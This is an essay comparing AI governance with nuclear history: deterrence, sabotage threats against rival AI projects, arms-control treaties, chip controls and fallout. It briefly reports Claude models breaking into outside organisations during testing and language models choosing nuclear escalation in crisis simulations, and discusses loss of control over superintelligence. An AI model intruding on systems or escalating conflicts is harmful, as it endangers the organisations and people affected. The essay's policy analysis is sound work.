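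Tallarita concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible, because some of the pressures that led to the atomic bomb are at work again. But Rhodes's book is about a case where people did build the bomb. German physicists also had curiosity, an enemy and national pride, yet their country didn't build one. Ord gives many examples of countries that failed to meet one of the scientific, engineering or political requirements. Chadwick was right that some country would act on the ideas, but only one could afford to during the war.

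People disagree about how much choice this leaves AI developers. The blog post *reflections on making the atomic bomb* extends its argument about the bomb to AI and doubts that a pause would make a long-term difference. In contrast, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and a responsibility to use it. Both can be right, because one person who resigns changes very little, but the physicists who censored themselves together in 1940 kept some results out of print.

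### Who pays, and who decides

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks political economy separates AI from the bomb. The Manhattan Project was a state programme, and DuPont, which built and ran the Hanford reactors, took a profit of one dollar. Tooze describes today's dangerous technologies as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". In a Financial Times column (2026), which Al Bayan published in Arabic, he traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, but the rush to expand has since tied it to Wall Street.

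The spending figures support him. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), one of Tooze's newsletters, cites an estimate that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of US economic output a year. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of output in its most expensive year. Tooze's column also cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. That is around $200 billion a year in today's money, less than a sixth of the annual figure for AI.

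Stopping now would therefore do much more economic harm. A colleague of Tooze observed that Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb without affecting the stock market, but a halt to AI could cause a crash. A government that copied the Manhattan Project would have to either take over this private investment or compete with it. But the nuclear arms race also involved private interests. Tooze says that contractors did their best to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep funding them.

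Tooze also complains that historical parallels are consoling. Faced with uncertainty, people look for a precedent and find a story that ended tolerably, such as a nuclear arms race that "was managed". This fairly describes politicians who invoke the Manhattan Project, since they are recalling a success, but it applies less well to people who cite the bomb as a warning. Tooze's observation that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not humanity is a stronger objection to their analogy. It makes the Manhattan Project the wrong episode to compare with extinction, because weapons able to threaten whole civilisations arrived with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

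Gibbons objects to the analogy on different grounds, and says people have least examined how it applies to command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can likewise make consequential decisions about releasing a model. She thinks this comparison is useful for showing how dangerous it is to give individuals so much responsibility. But a launch kills people within the hour, while a released model does damage later, when people use it maliciously, for example in cyber-attacks or to make biological weapons. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", which argues that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful technology for anyone to use and improve.

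This objection shifts attention from the rival abroad to misuse by the customers of American companies. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, a need that the case for racing leaves out. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, similarly think that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

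### How nuclear deterrence works

The United States won the race for the bomb and had a monopoly for four years, but it gained less power than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when America had only about 50 bombs. Once both countries had large arsenals, strategists explained why neither attacked the other with the theory of *mutual assured destruction*:

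1. Each side has enough nuclear weapons to do unbearable damage to the other.
2. Enough of these weapons would survive a surprise attack, because they are in submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos. Strategists call this a *second-strike capability*.
3. Each side believes that the other might really retaliate.
4. Neither side can therefore gain by striking first.

Suppose that an attacker would gain *G* from a successful first strike, that retaliation would cost it *C*, and that the chance of retaliation is *r*. A rational attacker holds back when

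*r* × *C* > *G*

If retaliation would harm an attacker a thousand times as much as the attack could benefit it, a chance of retaliation above 0.1% is enough to deter the attack. Deterrence can therefore work even when the threat is somewhat doubtful, as threats of mutual destruction always are. It can't prevent an accident, or deter a leader who wrongly believes that the other side has already fired.

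### Threatening to sabotage AI

This theory is the basis for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea developed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because they thought it would provoke the rival it was supposed to beat. China would have reason to fear both that the United States might use a superintelligence to dominate the world and that it might lose control of it and endanger everybody. In a line quoted by the Modern War Institute, the report compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

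A state that feared this outcome would try to prevent it. It could begin with spying, then corrupt a training run through hackers or insiders, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Any state considering a bid for dominance would expect such sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position. The scheme is attractive because it covers both misuse and loss of control, since a rival that fears either one has reason to sabotage the project.

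But sabotage deters in a different way from nuclear retaliation. It mostly takes away the prize, while a nuclear attack punishes the loser on top. Suppose that a successful project is worth *V*, costs *K* and fails through sabotage with probability *s*. The project is still worth attempting if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *K*

If dominance is worth a hundred times the cost of the project, saboteurs have to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the attempt irrational. So the more valuable people think superintelligence is, the less they will be deterred by a threat that might not work. The scheme could still work by stopping projects it failed to deter, but then states would be attacking one another regularly.

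Critics have focused on whether states would know when to act. In 1949, paper filters on American aircraft caught radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials still refused to believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute doubts that states will have a comparable way to detect superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually, if at all. In a later reply, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argued that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that states can spy on AI companies, tell one another what they won't accept, and watch for a project that hands AI research over to AI systems.

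Automated research would be a sensible red line if it happened all at once. But AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, so a government would have to decide how large a share is too large, then measure that share inside a foreign company. Two governments could easily reach different answers, and an attack that one considered self-defense would seem unprovoked to the other.

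Dispersed computing is another difficulty. A company can divide its work between distant data centres and store copies of its weights, so destroying one building may delay it by only months. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that hardening or dispersing data centres is slow and expensive, and that rivals could act before the work was finished. They are probably right about covert sabotage, which can also target staff and software. A threat to bomb is less believable, because a missile strike on an American data centre would risk nuclear war. China would seriously threaten one only if it thought losing the AI race was about as bad as that risk.

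### Would nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

That threat would change if AI made nuclear weapons useless, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could. 80,000 Hours has interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy about their Foreign Affairs essay on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. The main danger is to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Modern War Institute describes how AI might find submarines by their wakes or by tiny changes in sea temperature, and track mobile missiles continuously. A country that could locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons might be tempted to destroy them.

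The institute doesn't expect this to end deterrence, because the same technology helps the side that is hiding. AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed, and uncrewed underwater vehicles could imitate the signature of a missile submarine. Russia and Ukraine have each used decoys to make the other waste ammunition. A country's lead in finding weapons might therefore be brief, and the country might not know how long it would last. A commander planning a first strike would need to be confident of finding nearly every submarine, since a single one carries enough warheads to destroy many cities.

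This disagreement affects how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. If the country in second place can keep a few submarines hidden, the winner can't dictate terms to it, and there is less reason to hurry. If AI could expose every submarine, a country that saw its rival getting close would have a motive to attack while its own weapons still worked. The race could therefore become more dangerous as America got closer to winning.

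*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI might also strengthen nuclear deterrence. A leader whose country has already been destroyed has little to gain from retaliating, so an enemy may doubt that the leader would do it. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. Some American analysts want an AI version for the United States, according to the Modern War Institute. The drawback is that a machine can act on a false alarm.

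AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that the fear of AI starting a nuclear war crowds out more realistic threats. It describes a widely reported King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The models in the simulation could not launch real weapons, and Washington and Beijing have both promised to keep humans in control. But people who make the final decision can still depend on AI for the warning that prompts it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. A better warning system would be one of the opportunities.

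### Careful or lucky?

People who believe that the nuclear arms race "was managed" can point to more than 75 years in which two or more countries had the bomb and none used it against another. They also have to explain several near-disasters during that time.

| Year | What happened | What prevented disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **1961** | An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps | A simple switch stayed in the safe position |
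| **1962** | American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba, and its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo | Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is said to have refused his consent |
| **1979** | American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise | Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing |
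| **1983** | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that it was a false alarm |

The check in 1979 is the best evidence for good management, since officers compared independent sources and found the mistake. Engineers had also put several safety devices in the bomb that fell in 1961 so that it would not detonate if some of them failed. But the response to the Soviet false alarm depended partly on which officer was on duty. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and another officer might have passed the warning up.

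The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence of how large the risk was. If the chance of war is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding it for the 77 years from the first Soviet test to 2026 is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record of years without nuclear war makes an annual risk of 5% hard to believe. But that record is only about twice as likely if the annual risk was 0.1% as if it was 1%, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth. The record is also somewhat biased, because a war that killed nearly everyone would have left few people to count the peaceful years. The near misses are a reason to take the 1% figure seriously, although they also gave engineers and governments the chance to correct faults.

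AI developers can learn from accidents in the same way, as long as the accidents are survivable and leave someone time to respond. Petrov had minutes to question his computer's warning. Competing governments have a reason to shorten that time, whether by automating their missile warnings or by deploying a new model before a rival does. Anyone who cites the Cold War as evidence that such a competition can be safe is assuming that the annual risk was nearer to 0.1% than to 1%.

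## Can the agreements that limited nuclear weapons be copied for AI?

Governments relied on deterrence to avoid nuclear war, but from 1946 they also negotiated over which countries could have nuclear technology and who would check what they did with it. Three of these efforts now serve as templates for AI.

| | What countries had to do | The version for AI | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted)** | Hand all dangerous nuclear work to one international body | A single international body controls the most advanced AI | A race between states |
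| **International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957** | Let inspectors check civilian nuclear sites | Inspectors test AI projects above a certain size or capability | The most capable systems themselves |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Forgo the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology | Leading countries share AI's benefits with those that accept limits, and deny chips to the rest | Misuse by third parties |

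### One owner for everything dangerous

In March 1946, consultants including Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US State Department. They didn't believe that inspections alone could stop a country from secretly building bombs. They wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The agency would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly thought nobody could turn into a weapon. It would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

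President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes Baruch's speech of 14 June: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and had changed their plan. He left mining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from blocking that punishment with its Security Council veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the Americans giving up their bombs.

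Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months, keep the veto, and punish violations under their own laws. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other members understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. One was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and the secrecy of their uranium supplies, and that the Americans wanted both revealed before they decided whether to continue negotiating.

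Inspection posed a deeper problem. An agreement is possible only if one side can be reassured by inspections that the other can safely allow. The US military wanted to know what the Soviets could build, but a list of Soviet nuclear sites would also have shown it where to attack. The Soviets had reason to fear this. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed giving them an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have US atomic bombs dropped on their nuclear facilities.

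Neither government wanted the plan very much. American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and many doubted Soviet technical ability and expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for years. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock, such as Stalin's death, might have changed its course. But the problems of sequence and inspection didn't depend on anyone's personality, so they would probably come up again with AI.

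According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for AI, while admitting how much sovereignty countries would have to give up. The leading country would presumably want to inspect its rivals' data centres before handing over its best models, just as Baruch wanted to see Soviet uranium first. Hatz also summarises a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a 2026 blog post by Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

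### Counting the uranium

Governments next tried something like partial enforcement. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes nuclear power, and its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from civilian sites to make them.

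Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. For each site and period they calculate:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors check the operator's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the stores between visits. They aim to notice in time if anyone diverts a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A country would need about that much for a first bomb. Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that inspectors can also expose secret work by finding tiny traces of nuclear material.

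Afina and Lewis call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq's secret programme relied largely on undeclared sites, so balanced accounts of nuclear material at the declared ones proved little. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the country tested a bomb in 2006. Afina and Lewis still counted Iran as a success in 2023, two years before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. Other governments have to decide how to respond to what inspectors find.

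In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence. Its inspectors would examine any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict its use. Because they would inspect the systems themselves, they could catch loss of control as well as misuse. The IAEA's inspectors, however, know what to count and how much of it is dangerous. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium is alarming in any country and any year, but AI developers have no comparable figure.

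### The bargain of 1968

In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Its members made a bargain:

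- The five countries that had already tested a bomb promised not to help others get one, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- The other members promised never to acquire a bomb, and to accept IAEA inspections.
- All of them kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which they agreed to share.

Of McNamara's eight countries, China, Israel, India and South Africa built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. The treaty was not the only reason, since Japan and Germany also had American protection. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

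According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers, having rejected the Baruch Plan, could agree to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The dates fit, because the Soviet Union became able to retaliate reliably against American cities during the 1960s. But the treaty also required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan, which would eventually have taken away America's bombs. It let both countries keep theirs for the time being and called on everyone else to go without. A few leading AI powers might find a similar deal attractive even before they felt vulnerable to one another.

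O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a club of countries that would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict supplies of chips and other essentials to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues designed an "NPT+" that combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and a share of the benefits. Hatz notes that such clubs risk deepening global inequality, a complaint people also make about the nuclear treaty.

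Countries that gave up advanced AI for a promised share of its benefits would have reason to be wary, and would want that share guaranteed. More than half a century after the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, the world has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working power reactors (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

### Companies, copies and no Hiroshima

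Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. It is useful across the whole economy. It requires nothing as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. And its strategic value comes in degrees, while even one crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something other countries can't get elsewhere.

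The argument about degrees may not hold for future systems. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. People who want an IAEA for AI are worried about that case, so the argument has little force for them.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a clearer line between peaceful and military use. A power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, but an AI system that helps chemists develop drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich doubts that the nuclear line was ever so clear. She points out that governments had to negotiate it, and that most proliferation crises involved a disagreement about where it lay. She is right that AI's lack of an obvious line doesn't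 rule out an agreement. But AI negotiators would first need to find something to measure, because they have no equivalent of the enrichment percentages that nuclear negotiators could argue about.

AI is mostly developed by private companies, unlike nuclear weapons, but this probably doesn't rule out similar agreements. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Countries can still sign treaties and then bind their companies by law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think AI could have a similar rule.

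Copying is a more serious problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. A RAND report compares AI with encryption as well as nuclear technology, partly because governments find it harder to control things that aren't physical. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. MIT Press then printed the source code of one such program, PGP, as a book, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Model weights are much too long to print, and companies can guard them, but nobody could recall them after a leak either.

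Inspectors of AI models would also struggle to agree on what they had found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors reached agreement under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and both governments could accept the result. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet show whether a model is dangerous with evidence that all experts would accept.

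Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of two cities, and hope that governments won't need a comparable AI disaster before they act. Röhrlich considers this story too simple. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA, and several people involved believed that they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading anyway. The failure of the Baruch Plan only sixteen months after Hiroshima supports her view. The shock made people willing to consider radical ideas but did not produce an agreement, so an AI disaster might not either.

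### Are chips the new uranium?

Supporters of a treaty can answer some of these objections well by proposing to inspect hardware instead of software. Hatz reports that Baker studied how countries verified nuclear agreements and concluded that the problems of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that countries have handled before. Inspectors would have to focus on chips, and governments would have to develop the methods in advance. Even Klyman and Piliero accept that AI, like nuclear weapons, needs a scarce physical input, and they estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

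The number of chips a training run needs is easy to estimate. If the run takes *C* calculations, each chip does *r* useful calculations a second, and the run lasts *t* seconds, the developer needs

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*)

In a hypothetical example, an AI training run of 10²⁷ calculations over 100 days would need about 290,000 chips if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. That many chips would be hard to hide, as would their power supply. If better methods cut the calculations needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, the developer would need about 11,000 chips after three years and about 1,200 after five. A limit on chips would therefore have to keep tightening, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb.

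Sastry and colleagues, who argued in detail for governing computing power, acknowledge two more limits, according to Hatz. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and a company could undermine the controls by releasing a trained model's weights. Controls on chips are therefore more useful against new, more capable systems than against misuse of models that criminals can already download.

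Horowitz and Kahn doubt that controls on chips would last. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. But early control of uranium didn't last either. In the 1940s the United States secretly tried to monopolise the world's high-grade ore, and General Groves thought the Soviet Union couldn't make do with its own low-grade ore. The shortage only delayed the Soviet bomb. Chip controls could similarly gain time for an agreement, though they can't replace one.

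### Control the technology, or forbid particular uses?

A government can restrict an AI system in advance because of what it is able to do, or leave it unrestricted and punish people who use it to cause harm. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues mainly for punishing harmful use. He was writing after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some commentators defended the designation by saying that no government would let a private company dictate how the army used nuclear weapons.

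Patel thinks AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas and bombers, but free societies responded by banning or regulating the dangerous applications rather than letting the state take over every factory. He would ban destructive uses of AI that would be unacceptable from a human, such as cyberattacks. He would also limit what governments may do with AI, starting with mass surveillance.

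He also distrusts the people who would enforce the controls. He says terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague enough for a power-hungry leader to abuse. An official could decide that a model trained to refuse surveillance work was dangerously autonomous and forbid it. This is a serious objection to any AI agency with broad powers. Comparisons with the IAEA tend to hide it, because an inspector who finds enriched uranium can at least show other people the measurement.

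His history supports his conclusion less than he suggests. The ban on using poison gas did not protect Ethiopia, and under the later treaty against making and owning chemical weapons, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. Industrial societies have regulated uses when the harm was limited and they could find the culprit afterwards. For weapons that could kill thousands of people before anyone intervened, they have often controlled the capability too.

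A ban on harmful uses would also do little about loss of control, because no user would have chosen the harm. Patel agrees that it would be unacceptable to leave the technology in private hands if one company gained an insurmountable lead and might take over the world. He expects many companies to compete instead, but competition wouldn't help if several of them built systems that nobody could control.

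Some people who reject the nuclear template still favour control in advance over regulating uses. Afina and Lewis, and Horowitz and Kahn, recommend the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. That agency makes companies show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a legislative proposal for testing the most advanced models. Such testing may be a reasonable compromise, but a rule that applies only at the point of sale comes too late for some dangers. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations did so during testing.

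Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that the nuclear comparison makes AI look too safe. Bombs aren't smarter than people and can't copy or improve themselves. Scientists understand how they work and can calculate the size of an explosion in advance. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Bomb factories are fairly easy to find, and politicians take nuclear weapons seriously. He slightly overstates how well physicists can predict explosions, since they badly underestimated the Castle Bravo test, but most of these differences are real.

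Horowitz and Kahn emphasise some of the same differences. They and Yudkowsky all think AI will be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, but Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should work through ordinary regulators and standards bodies, while Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build the most powerful systems. In a 2023 essay for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments tracking every advanced chip sold and willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons therefore don't show how strictly to control AI. That depends on how much damage an uncontained system would do, which we can't learn from the history of nuclear treaties.

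Yudkowsky's proposal would also face the Baruch Plan's problem of how to punish a great power. Critics of the plan observed in 1946 that the veto hardly mattered, because the final penalty for breaking the treaty was war, and any country could declare war without a vote.

### Détente before parity

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to negotiate immediately. He proposes a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system used to protect networks. He fears that China might expect an American cyberattack and take control of Taiwan and its chip factories first. He also wants AI companies to stop releasing ever more capable models to the public, so his agreement would restrict the capabilities of models as well as their uses.

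The nuclear record is awkward for his argument that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, but it refused, and he acknowledges that it wasn't ready to discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up.

A better argument is that mutual vulnerability could arrive much sooner this time. The Soviets needed four years to test a bomb and more than a decade after that to build a reliable means of retaliation. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including foreign ones, would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. But the same speed makes "Mythos-level" a poor threshold for a treaty. Ferguson was writing in June, and by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a much harder test network than any that Mythos Preview had beaten. If negotiators took three years, as they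 did in Geneva, the treaty might set a limit that every leading model had long since passed.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits. In the meantime, they recommend *confidence-building measures*, in which rivals reduce the danger by being more open with each other without giving anything up. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying a 1972 US-Soviet agreement to avoid incidents at sea. It restricted how ships behaved, not which ships each navy could have, and required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly warn one another about AI accidents or the start of a large training run. But promises about behaviour can be fragile when nobody checks them. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal companies' secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

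Fujimoto and Benz also want AI researchers to take a leading role, because diplomats can't invent the missing tests. That seems right, but physicists did lead in 1946. They wrote the most detailed plan for international control, then a financier changed it and two governments that didn't trust each other failed to agree on it. The nuclear precedent has also weakened since people began recommending it for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

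### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now seeking a more modest agreement than any of the three nuclear templates. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

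EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human ability to intervene in AI systems' actions, incident reporting by developers, and independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law.

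The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the governments an agreement would most need are already members. But its declarations aren't binding, and it has no inspectors. Governments could also agree to the principle of human control more easily than they could verify it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government could therefore sign the compact in good faith without knowing whether its companies were complying.

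Incident reporting has the best nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention at the IAEA that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It took effect that October, during the Cold War, and did not require anyone to give up a weapon or a reactor. A similar rule for AI would help against both misuse and loss of control, and rivals could accept it without first agreeing which is worse. It would depend more on honesty, though, because an AI company's accident releases no radiation for other countries to detect.

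## What do nuclear testing and fallout say about harms that build up slowly?

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are about preventing a sudden disaster. In CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack instead compare AI with *nuclear winter*, the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. CISAC is Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published the essay. The argument has four steps:

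1. The 2023 statement on AI risk put extinction from AI beside nuclear war, which people tend to picture as immediate and total.
2. This picture dates from the early Cold War. Researchers have since learned that a nuclear war could also set off a complex chain of indirect effects.
3. AI is already disrupting society indirectly. Disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and mass-produced synthetic media weaken democracy and people's shared sense of reality.
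4. It is therefore more useful to think of AI as a disruption to global systems than as a bomb.

A disaster's indirect effects can do more harm than its direct ones. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill 360 million people directly and cause more than five billion to starve.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also warn against repeating the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. A government that imagines only total destruction or complete safety can easily justify one more weapon. Similarly, someone who counts only extinction as an AI catastrophe could overlook damage that kills no one but makes a society much worse at governing itself.

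Nuclear winter is an odd example of gradual harm, though. Only a nuclear war would cause one, so preventing the war would prevent the winter, whereas polarisation has no single trigger. The cold could also set in within weeks and kill most of humanity, so the comparison is no more reassuring than the one it is meant to replace. Scientists are still working out how large a war would have to be to cause a nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that a limited exchange might not cause an irreversible one, and that a United Nations panel will report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

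Bird (2025), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, uses an even stronger image for present harm, the journalist Maria Ressa's phrase "silent nuclear holocaust in our information ecosystem". The phrase illustrates the harm AI is doing without measuring it. Nuclear testing is a better precedent because it made people ill over many years without a war, and researchers have tried to count them.

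### Islanders, downwinders and miners

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb was about three times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Adults on Rongelap absorbed about 7,600 milligrays in the thyroid gland, and young children absorbed about three times as much. The dose from natural sources is about one milligray a year. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that radiation certainly played a role in the death of one of its crew.

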